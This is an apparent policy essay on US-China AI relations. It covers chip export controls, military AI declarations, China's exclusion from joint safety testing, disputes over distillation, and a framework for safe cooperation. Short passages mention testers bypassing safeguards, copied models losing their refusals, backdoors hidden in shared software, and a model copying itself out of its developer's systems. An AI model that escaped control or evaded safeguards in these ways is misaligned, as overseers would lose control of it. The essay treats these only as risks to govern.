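After four years of controls, the best Chinese models are still only four to eight months behind the best American ones, by most careful estimates. Critics take this as proof that the controls have failed, but nobody knows how large the gap would be without them. The controls have also never worked as intended, so the gap is a poor test of what strict enforcement would do.

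Some of the best evidence comes from DeepSeek. It reported training its V3 model, the basis for the R1 model that shook American technology shares in January 2025, on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rule and could sell it freely in China until the 2023 rule. DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to compensate for the slower links between these chips. V3 shows that skilled people can do a great deal with a restricted chip and that the 2022 rule still allowed the sale of a very good one. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was never money but the embargo on advanced chips.

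Chinese companies have also worked hard to get American chips, including by renting them abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of the AI Diffusion Rule, the chip analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, roughly Meta's worldwide total at the start of 2024, and that ByteDance and other Chinese companies accounted for a lot of it. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that chips rented abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

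There are also allegations that Chinese companies evaded the controls. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow into China. DePue cited his own research, but a social media post is weak evidence for an accusation against four companies. Even if true, the claim would not by itself show smuggling, because a company could have rented Blackwell chips in another country before the November rule.

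All this suggests that the controls do constrain Chinese companies, which would not rent data centres in Malaysia or risk a scandal over banned chips if Chinese chips were just as good and plentiful. But the leaks have been large enough to keep the leading Chinese laboratories close behind the American ones. The controls have most likely delayed the Chinese laboratories by some months and made them spend a good deal of money and effort. They have also probably limited how many customers the laboratories can serve more than how good their best models are.

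The effect may also be growing. Chips last for several years, so a company that stocked up on H800s in 2023 could keep using them long after the rule changed, while American laboratories moved to newer chips. If the November rule works, it will reduce a source that supplies perhaps a quarter of China's computing power. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, which do about as many operations as the same number of H100s, would be nearly three times the new limit for a rented cluster. The next year or two should therefore be a better test of the controls than the last four years have been.

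### Do the controls help or harm cooperation on safety?

China did not pull back from cooperation on AI safety after each new chip control, although the controls could plausibly damage that cooperation by making it harder for the United States to ask for China's trust. China came to the Bletchley summit two weeks after the rule of October 2023, and it signed the Paris statement in February 2025, a month after the AI Diffusion Rule. The text that it declined to sign, in Seoul in May 2024, did not follow any new control of that size.

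Chinese officials apparently keep the chip dispute separate from AI safety summits when they only have to attend and sign a declaration, the two easiest forms of participation. The controls are more likely to harm cooperation on joint testing or verified limits. No talks on either have gone far enough to show this, so the argument rests on how the controls affect incentives to cooperate.

Many safety researchers like the idea of capping the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, with inspectors to check compliance. If American negotiators proposed such a cap, it would look to a Chinese official a lot like the export controls, which also limit how much computing power Chinese companies can use, and which the United States justifies partly by the dangers of frontier AI. A cap agreed today would probably freeze an American lead, so the official could reasonably suspect that safety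 was a pretext, even if the person proposing the cap was sincere.

The chip controls have already hurt the prospects for verifying a safety agreement. One promising way to check a limit on training is to track where advanced chips are and what they are doing, perhaps using functions built into the chips. American senators have proposed that the Commerce Department track AI chips for a different purpose, to catch smugglers, and Chinese regulators brought up such proposals when they questioned Nvidia about the H20. Chinese officials now have a public reason to treat a chip that reports its location as an American spying device, though a safety agreement might one day need both countries to accept such chips.

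The controls also give China a reason to make its own chips, which worries people on both sides of the argument. A member of Congress passed on to the Bureau of Industry and Security a constituent's complaint that the 2022 rule was too broad and would shut out even basic American products, which foreign ones, including Chinese ones, would replace. If that happens with advanced chips on a large scale, Washington can no longer track how much computing power China has, and it loses a means of checking any agreement. The controls are only partly responsible for China's push to make its own chips, though. Beijing wanted to be self-sufficient well before 2022, and would very likely have kept trying even if Nvidia had been free to sell it everything.

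Supporters of the controls reply that a lead gives companies time for safety work. If Chinese laboratories are seven months behind, an American company can use a few of those months to test a model without falling behind China. But its closest competitors are usually other American companies, as they were in 2023, and the chip controls do not slow those companies down. A lead over China mainly helps a government that is willing to restrain its own companies, because the government can point to the lead when they complain that China will overtake them.

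Time is more clearly useful for defence. If a closed American model becomes dangerously good at breaking into networks months before any downloadable model does, software companies can use those months to find and fix security flaws. This works even if no American laboratory slows down and China does not cooperate. It is probably the best safety argument for the controls, but it supports managing without Chinese cooperation, and officials who believe the controls are enough will have less interest in negotiating.

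The controls could also give the United States leverage to seek cooperation. China badly wants the chips, so Washington could offer them in return for safety commitments, such as testing models before release or reporting serious accidents. That would work only if Beijing believed that the controls might be eased and that the easing depended on what it did about safety. The Trump administration has shown that the controls are negotiable, but in exchange it got 15% of the revenue from H20 sales to China and 25% from H200 sales. Neither deal required anything of China on AI safety.

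China also has leverage. In October 2025, after the American rule on subsidiaries, it announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, chips and weapons. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year. Lutnick's reported reluctance to act against Megaspeed also suggests that China has leverage, if Trump described it correctly. Tightening the chip controls may now hurt the United States, and American officials have already traded away some of the concessions they could have offered by loosening them.

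## Declarations on military AI: which ones China joined

The United States justifies its chip controls by citing what China's armed forces might do with AI, but the two governments have seldom tried to agree on how armed forces should use it. One attempt was the first international summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in February 2023, nine months before the Bletchley summit. The Dutch foreign and defence ministries hosted it, with South Korea as co-host. It was the first international summit on military AI and drew some 2,000 delegates, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023).

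At the summit on 16 February, China endorsed a joint "call to action" but not the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which American officials presented there. Both texts cover the same subject and neither is legally binding, so comparing them is a good way to work out what Beijing objected to.

### Two texts from The Hague

The call to action (REAIM 2023) has 25 points and addresses companies and universities as well as governments. The first sixteen points are mostly acknowledgements, for example that nobody can fully anticipate how AI will affect warfare. In the other nine, the endorsing governments "invite" states to write national strategies, "support" research and "encourage" the exchange of good practice. Their firmest promise is to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions in which armed forces use AI. They also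 note that a country that adopts AI too slowly may fall behind militarily. They do not mention nuclear weapons.

More than 60 countries, including the United States and China, signed the declaration, according to *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* (Sterling, 2023). RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, put the number at over 50 and said those states had also drafted it. Israel attended but did not sign, and the organisers had not invited Russia. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told Sterling that states could now develop military AI however they liked "as long as they can say it is 'responsible'".

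The American declaration is for states only and is more specific. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, print the version that governments endorsed that November, with a commentary. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, had helped to develop it. It contains ten measures, and under them armed forces should, among other things:

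- have senior officials oversee any system whose failure would have serious consequences;
- make sure their own staff can audit the data and methods behind a system;
- train users to resist automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily;
- define what each system is for, and test it throughout its life;
- be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

States that endorse the declaration promise to carry out these measures, say publicly that they have endorsed it, release "appropriate information" about what they have done, and keep meeting. Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, announced the first 32 endorsements on 1 November 2023, the opening day of the Bletchley summit. Later that month, Wang reported in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* that 45 states had joined, but China had not. By March 2024 the total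 was 54, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

### Content, authorship or scrutiny

Beijing is unlikely to have objected to the ten measures in principle. A competent army would want most of them, because an unreliable weapon endangers the troops who use it. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, released later in 2023, also supports human control and testing based on level of risk.

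The declaration's American authorship may better explain why China did not endorse it. Its drafters took the measure on bias from the Pentagon's ethical principles, and Steene and Jenks cite a Pentagon directive as the model for review by senior officials. If China had endorsed the declaration, it would have helped turn American defence policy into an international norm, and the Americans would have called the follow-up meetings. China's representative in The Hague, Tan Jian, told the summit that countries should work through the United Nations and "oppose seeking absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI".

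Washington also cares who writes the rules. At UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2023, the chair proposed that such weapons should be reliable, explainable and traceable. *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, Boulanin's chapter for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, notes that the strongest resistance came from countries that had already adopted such principles for their own forces, such as the United States and Britain. They argued that the existing laws of war contain no such requirements.

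But authorship does not explain why China abstained at the UN, the forum Tan had recommended. On 1 November 2023, the day China joined the Bletchley Declaration, a committee of the General Assembly voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons, drafted by a group of states led by Austria. The resolution did little more than put the subject on the Assembly's agenda and ask the secretary-general to collect governments' views. It passed by 164 votes to 5, with the United States in favour and China among the eight countries that abstained.

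The remaining explanation is that China wants to avoid scrutiny of its armed forces. In its simplest form, this explanation also fails, because the American declaration provides for hardly any scrutiny. Steene and Jenks explain that only a country's own defence staff need to be able to audit its systems, and each government decides what information is "appropriate" to release. A secretive government could therefore endorse the declaration and still publish only general statements.

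American authorship was probably reason enough for Beijing to reject the declaration, but China also seems to have been wary of anything that might tie its armed forces to detailed commitments, whoever wrote it. If it had accepted specific measures, other governments could have asked which senior official reviewed a new Chinese drone, or how the army had tested it. The UN resolution was mild, but it could also lead to limits on weapons later. Analysts told Wang that China was more interested in multilateral discussion than in agreeing to limit its military options, which fits both the abstention and the two decisions in The Hague.

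### Seoul and A Coruña

The organisers of REAIM held two more summits, which make it possible to check this explanation against later decisions.

| Text | Date | States endorsing | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague | February 2023 | Over 50 or over 60, depending on the count | Yes | Yes |
| American political declaration | November 2023 | 54 by March 2024 | No | Yes |
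| REAIM blueprint for action, Seoul | September 2024 | About 60 | No | Yes |
| REAIM pathways to action, A Coruña | February 2026 | 45 by July 2026 | No | No |

The Seoul summit is the best test, because the Netherlands and South Korea were again behind it. China had accepted their first text but stayed out of the second, as Lee reported in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*. One difference was that the second text dealt with nuclear weapons. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a journalist described the text as ruling out the use of AI in nuclear launches. If that was Beijing's objection, it was brief, because Xi accepted much the same principle two months later.

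In A Coruña, in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day. The list has since grown to 45 in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). The signatories accepted 20 principles, such as human responsibility for weapons that use AI, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reports that strained relations between Washington and its European allies made some countries hesitate. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told her that some were also uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. (Waldersee's article has China outside both earlier texts, but China did sign in The Hague.)

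The United States did not join the A Coruña declaration either, so fear of an American-led group is a poor explanation for China's absence, though Beijing may have decided before it knew what Washington would do. Some of China's friends did sign. Pakistan, Kenya and Georgia all joined the declaration and have since joined WAICO.

### Why the Bletchley agenda left out armed forces

The Bletchley summit's agenda left out military AI. In the official guide, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government limited the agenda to misuse, particularly by "non-state actors", and loss of control, neither of which covers an army using AI as its commanders intend. The guide left bias, misinformation and job losses to other forums and did not mention military use.

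The officials gave no reason for this in the guide, but a few are easy to infer. Military AI already had its own forums in REAIM and the Geneva talks, and Boulanin describes REAIM as the 2023 summit for military AI and Bletchley as the one for civilian AI. Including military subjects would also have made it far harder to agree on a joint text with China, and Wu had no authority over the Chinese army.

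Britain also had its own military interests to consider. A House of Lords committee complained in December 2023 that the summit "did not cover defence", Computer Weekly reports. The government replied that its priority was to get the most military capability out of AI in the face of adversaries who "are unlikely to be as responsible", according to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI*. A government with that priority would be reluctant to discuss limits with China, a likely adversary. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, made a similar complaint about the civilian summit in Seoul in May 2024, calling military AI "the elephant in the room".

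It was sensible to leave out military AI to get China's signature. But military AI still affects the civilian talks, because AI is dual-use and companies develop most of the technology that armies want. The governments that met in The Hague acknowledged this in their call to action.

China's policy of military-civil fusion makes it harder to separate civilian from military AI. Xi made the policy a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 he became chairman of a new commission to direct it. Officials encourage private companies and universities to work on military projects, and the defence industry to share its technology with civilian firms. Some Chinese AI laboratories may have no military customers, but because of the policy, an American official cannot assume that a Chinese company's promise about civilian AI has no military implications.

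Beijing can say much the same about the United States. In 2025 the Pentagon agreed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. An American company can turn such work down. In 2018, after its staff protested, Google chose not to renew a contract for analysing drone footage. A Chinese company would probably find it much harder to refuse.

If the two governments agreed to delay the public release of any model with dangerous hacking skills until it had passed safety tests, each army could still use the model in the meantime, and the military race would continue. If the delay also covered the armed forces, each side would want to check the other's military programmes, which neither is likely to allow. A civilian agreement is therefore workable only if it deals with something neither army wants, such as a terrorist with a pathogen or a system that nobody controls.

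The fear behind this is that restraint would benefit a rival. In A Coruña, Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, called it a "prisoner's dilemma" and told Waldersee that Russia and China were moving very fast. The comparison fits weapons better than runaway AI, because an army gains from a faster targeting system even if its enemy has one too, while nobody gains from losing control of a model. Tan's warning against "absolute military advantage" looks like the same fear from the side that is behind, though that side also has an obvious interest in asking the leader to slow down.

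### Human control over nuclear weapons

The United States and China agreed on one military subject where neither had to fear that the other would gain an advantage. Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also agreed that both countries should develop military AI in "a prudent and responsible manner", a phrase too vague to rule out much. The official Chinese summary also included the nuclear point, according to Dawn.

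Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that it was the first time the two countries had made such a statement. He described a longer-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field, and said, "You need to start somewhere." He did not believe anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI. When a journalist pointed out that China had refused the Seoul text, Sullivan would not explain what had changed, saying only that the two sides had not had this agreement when Biden and Xi met a year earlier.

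The two governments could agree on the statement mainly because it required little sacrifice. A mistaken launch ordered by a faulty system in either country could destroy both, and no leader gains by giving up the most important decision he could ever make. Each side therefore has good reason to keep a human in charge whatever the other does, so this promise, unlike most about AI, does not depend on trust. If Sullivan was right about their plans, neither government had to give up anything it intended to do. China was also one of two authors in Lima, whereas in Seoul it would have been one of sixty signatories to a much longer document.

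Governments may be more tempted to automate than this suggests. One that expects a first strike to kill its leaders might want a machine to guarantee retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s for roughly that purpose, although by most accounts a human crew still had to make the final launch. Faster missiles would increase the temptation by leaving less time to decide. A public statement may help somewhat, because a general who proposed such a system would have to ask his president to go back on it.

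Nobody can verify the Lima statement, however. Arms control usually deals with things that inspectors can count, such as missiles and silos. Sullivan himself drew this distinction, describing arms control as a matter of how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. Human control depends on software and procedures inside a country's most secret systems. To prove that a person makes the decision, a government would have to show its rival how it passes launch orders, and so perhaps how to block them. Even then, it could change the software after the inspectors left.

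Inspectors would also find it hard to determine what counts as human control. Under the Lima statement, AI could still sort the warning data, assess whether an attack is real and recommend a response, as long as a person made the decision. A president with only a few minutes to act might simply accept the recommendation of a system that had never been wrong before. The American declaration calls for training armed forces to guard against this automation bias, which inspectors could not detect by examining the equipment.

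Neither country has since been willing to put the principle into a wider agreement. In 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, and every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). In September 2025 an expert commission that grew out of the Hague summit recommended a legally binding agreement on human control over nuclear decisions, but the governments in A Coruña left it out. RSIS was not surprised, because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals.

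### The unwritten understanding of November 2026

Donald Trump and Xi appear to have reached an agreement on military AI that covers more than nuclear weapons when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but the evidence is thin. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's official name for advanced AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted the agreement among the trip's major achievements.

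According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes it. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump did say he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted by Rediff (2026), reported more generally that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", a position China has held publicly since 2023. That is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm it, since it does not mention military decisions. In Lima, by contrast, the White House had published the sentence and the Chinese summary had echoed it.

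Bessent's wording is also ambiguous. He first referred to "any" military decision, then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would violate the first version but perhaps not the others. "Involved" is also weaker than the Lima statement's "human control", because a person who is only informed could count as involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained what "major" means or how anyone would monitor compliance.

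The promise covers much more than the one in Lima, and it would be harder for both sides to keep. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to decide faster than its enemies, and every human approval takes time. He supported the understanding, but warned that unless the two countries define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's advice. The American armed forces are moving in the same direction. Seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

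Bessent said the United States "must stay ahead" in AI, but he saw no conflict between competing with China and the understanding, because competition had nothing to do with whether a human should approve a major operation. He is right if approval means a commander's order at the start, which most armies would require anyway. The understanding would then allow Hegseth's new command to go ahead as planned, along with most of what Liao says the Chinese army wants.

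## Safety testing: why China is kept out and what could be shared

Testing another country's AI models reveals information that a rival would want, whereas governments can promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions without disclosing anything. The ten countries that agreed at Bletchley to work together on testing left China out, and so does the network of institutes that most of them have since formed. These countries have good reasons to keep some tests from Beijing, but much of the network's work is not secret.

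### The network and China's counterpart

The network dates from November 2024, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Its mission statement, in the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, lists research and testing among four areas of work, but commits members to sharing the most relevant research results only "as appropriate". UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Kenya is the only member that did not join the testing statement at Bletchley. Germany and Italy joined that statement but take part in the network only through the EU.

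In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that Britain had become its coordinator. CADE describes the change as a move towards rigorous and comparable methods. The new name also suited Britain and the United States, which had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes.

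The members have run several joint tests. The first, in late 2024, examined Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, on academic knowledge, command of several languages and tendency to make things up. The next covered ten languages, including Mandarin. In July 2025 the members reported on a test of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Part of that test covered hacking.

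A Chinese expert could have joined the first two exercises without learning anything of military value, and might have helped grade the Mandarin answers. Smaller groups do the more sensitive testing. Britain and the United States jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model for biological and cyber abilities before its full release in December 2024, without China or Kenya.

China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), appeared in February 2025, just before the Paris summit. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, describes it as China's attempt to join international discussions after the network had left it out. The Chinese name translates roughly as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development first. "Network" is also more accurate than "Association", because CnAISDA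 links several existing institutions, according to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* from IAPS, an American think tank.

This structure makes cooperation harder, because a foreign institute that wanted to run a test with CnAISDA would have to settle which university or laboratory would do the work and who in the government would see the results. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls CnAISDA's emergence a pivotal moment for frontier AI governance in China, but expects it to face substantial challenges at home and growing tension abroad. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* also describes obstacles to CnAISDA turning its ambition into influence, though the Shanghai AI conference in the summer of 2025 gave it a chance to meet foreign counterparts.

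Joint work with Chinese bodies has mostly consisted of writing papers and reports together. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). In AI safety research, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the United States' most frequent foreign partner. Chinese experts also contributed to the scientific report that governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit.

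A more recent example is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led international organisation. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University. Contributors included staff from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and MiniMax, and people from the British Standards Institution and European safety groups. But there is no public sign that experts from either side have tested an unreleased model from the other.

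### What a test can give away

Suppose British and Chinese experts wanted to test together whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They would need questions too hard for an amateur and a marking guide with the right answers, and only people who know a good deal about such weapons could write either. The finished test would contain some of the knowledge that would make the model dangerous, because anyone who read it would learn which problems a weapon-maker has to solve.

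The results are sensitive too. A rival's intelligence service can use hacking scores to learn what the other country can now do and where it is weak. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a precise test would also help someone trying to build a model with a dangerous ability, because they could use it to check whether each new version is getting closer.

Testers also try to get past a model's safeguards, because a refusal reveals little about what the model could do for a determined criminal. Their notes then describe weaknesses that an attacker could use until the developer fixes them. The same weaknesses may well exist in other companies' models.

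To interpret a test score, testers may ask how the developer trained the model and on what data. They also have to get the best possible performance out of the model, which researchers call elicitation. Bucknall and colleagues give the harmless example of telling models to "think step by step", which greatly improved their results on many tasks. Some developers later built the instruction into their products. A Chinese tester who learned a new elicitation technique from an American tester could use it to improve a Chinese model.

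Allies face the same problems. Britain and the United States can manage them partly because they have shared intelligence and nuclear secrets for decades, with vetted staff and rules about who may see what. China and the West have no comparable arrangement. Beijing would also object, since American testers inside DeepSeek would learn as much as Chinese testers inside OpenAI.

### The dispute over distillation

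Safety testers put thousands of hard questions to a model and keep the answers. Someone who wants to copy the model can do the same, then use the answers to train another model, a technique called distillation. In 2026 the US government accused Chinese companies of doing this covertly on a huge scale, so it is now even less likely to give Chinese experts special access to American models.

The companies complained first. Mahmood, a witness at a congressional hearing in April 2026, cited a February memo in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to take American capabilities. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had created 24,000 fraudulent accounts and used them for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to The Next Web. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, so a single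 account might have looked like an ordinary busy customer.

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, made the same accusation in a memo to federal agencies. He wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports. He claimed that they used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to avoid detection, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. He promised to share information with American companies and help them coordinate their defences, but imposed no sanctions. The day before, a House committee had advanced a bill that would authorise sanctions.

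America's National Security Agency, FBI and cyber-defence agency CISA went further on 8 September and named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies estimated that billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process, had been taken since 2024, and thought the Chinese government probably knew.

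China rejected these accusations. Its embassy in Washington called the April memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and said that Beijing attached great importance to protecting intellectual property. When asked about the September advisory, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said she had not read the reports but that China's progress came from self-reliance and open cooperation (Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026)).

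The Commerce Ministry gave a fuller answer, in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and accused Washington of double standards because American companies had distilled Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, but offered to discuss AI risks on equal terms.

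There is good evidence that Chinese developers train models on the output of American ones. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and government documents, many of which openly describe this practice, known as distillation. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese government documents encourage distillation in manufacturing, but they do not tell companies to distil American models.

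The public evidence for a covert campaign is weaker. An academic paper that names its source is very different from a network of fake accounts. Outsiders have to rely on American companies and agencies to judge whether the accounts existed and who was behind them, because only they can see the records. Their claims are plausible, but the companies compete with the firms they accuse.

The Commerce Ministry is right that distillation is a normal technique, and Reuters notes that it is not illegal. But the ministry's charge of double standards is only partly fair. DeepSeek published its R1 model under a licence that allows distillation, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competing ones. Using false accounts to get around such terms is different from downloading a free model.

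People also disagree about how much distillation explains China's progress. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, thousands of times more than a few billion tokens of copied answers. That comparison understates the value of the copied answers, because developers need far less data in the later stages of training, when a model learns to reason and follow instructions. Still, billions of tokens would not be enough to build a frontier model, and the agencies' word "core" is probably too strong.

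American and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July 2026. The Americans warned that some distillation could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese defended the technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but made no specific commitments.

Distillation also raises a safety problem. Kratsios warned in his memo that copying lets people strip security protocols from the resulting models. A copied model can have the original's skill at chemistry but lack its refusals to help with weapons, unless the company doing the copying trains those in as well.

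### Which kinds of cooperation are safest

Bucknall and colleagues try to separate the safety work that rivals could share from what they should keep to themselves. They start with past cases of cooperation between rivals. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Early links were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons, and an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

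AI safety techniques are often hard to separate from the technology they make safe. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce more of the kind they prefer, makes models safer but also much more useful. Bucknall and colleagues therefore ask whether a joint project could advance dangerous AI capabilities in general, help the rival more than one's own side, expose sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

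They put these questions to four areas of work. The table condenses their reasoning.

| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: ways to check claims about models, chips or data centres | Mostly unlikely | Avoidable, if each side checks only claims both already know | Possible, especially through inspections and chip designs | Possible, through hidden backdoors |
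| Protocols: shared definitions, standards and good practice | Unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable, by choice of subject | Little, though states can bend standards in their favour |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and software for research | Possible, but probably a small effect | Possible, but hard to hide | Low for general testing software | High, through misuse or tampering |
| Evaluations: tests of what a model can do | Unlikely, except indirectly | Likely if the parties share elicitation methods | High for weapons and hacking, low for bias or false content | Low for shared question sets, higher for joint tests |

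They consider cooperation easier on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. But they do not want governments to give up on the harder areas, where the risk depends heavily on the particular project.

The framework rests on careful judgement rather than experiment. It covers the risks of cooperation and leaves the benefits for later research, so it can identify harmless projects without showing that they are worth doing. None of the paper's 22 authors works at a Chinese institution, and a Chinese team might have given more weight to other dangers, such as the risk that the United States would use verification to locate China's chips. The paper is still the most useful guide available, because it breaks "cooperation on AI safety" into pieces small enough for a government to accept or refuse.

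### Incident lists, biological tests and verification tools

A shared list of incident types is a protocol, and one of the easiest things for rivals to write together. Without discussing any real model, two governments could agree that certain events count as serious, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's computers or helping with an attack on a power grid. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), so officials could use such a list immediately.

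Governments would still argue over the details. The World Internet Conference defines an AI incident as an event with consequences such as injury, damage to infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property. On a strict reading, this excludes a model that broke out of a test but did no damage, which is the kind of warning other governments would most want. Britain and China would also disagree about what infringes someone's rights. A list limited to physical harm, cyber-attacks and loss of control, with near misses included, would avoid most of these problems.

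Actual reports are more sensitive than the list. A government that reports an escape reveals that one of its companies has a model capable of escaping. Many governments would also have little to report, because their companies do not have to tell them about incidents. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that only six had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Seven had such arrangements for notifying other countries and holding joint exercises.

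A joint test for biological misuse would be among the riskiest to share. Both sides would have to exchange dangerous questions, elicitation methods and probably a version of the model without its safeguards. Western governments are right to exclude China from such tests, and China would have good reason to decline if invited.

The United States and China could still each test their own models with secret questions and tell the other how they chose the questions, how many experts marked the answers, and what score would lead them to delay a release. The exchange of testing practice that Washington and Beijing have planned could include this. But neither side could check the other's results. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure environments in which developers' models can be tested without the developers seeing the questions. If these work reliably, an outside institute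 could check a result without handing over its test.

Verification tools are a promising subject for joint research even though governments are very far from agreeing on limits that anyone could verify, because the research commits nobody to using the tools. Some tools would also do little to improve anyone's models, such as a method for proving how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Western and Chinese academics have already proposed work on verification at one of their unofficial meetings.

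The Cold War offers a good precedent. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site so that both governments could see how well the measuring methods worked. Each side trusted the methods more because its own scientists had tried them, and the experiment helped the two governments complete a treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests.

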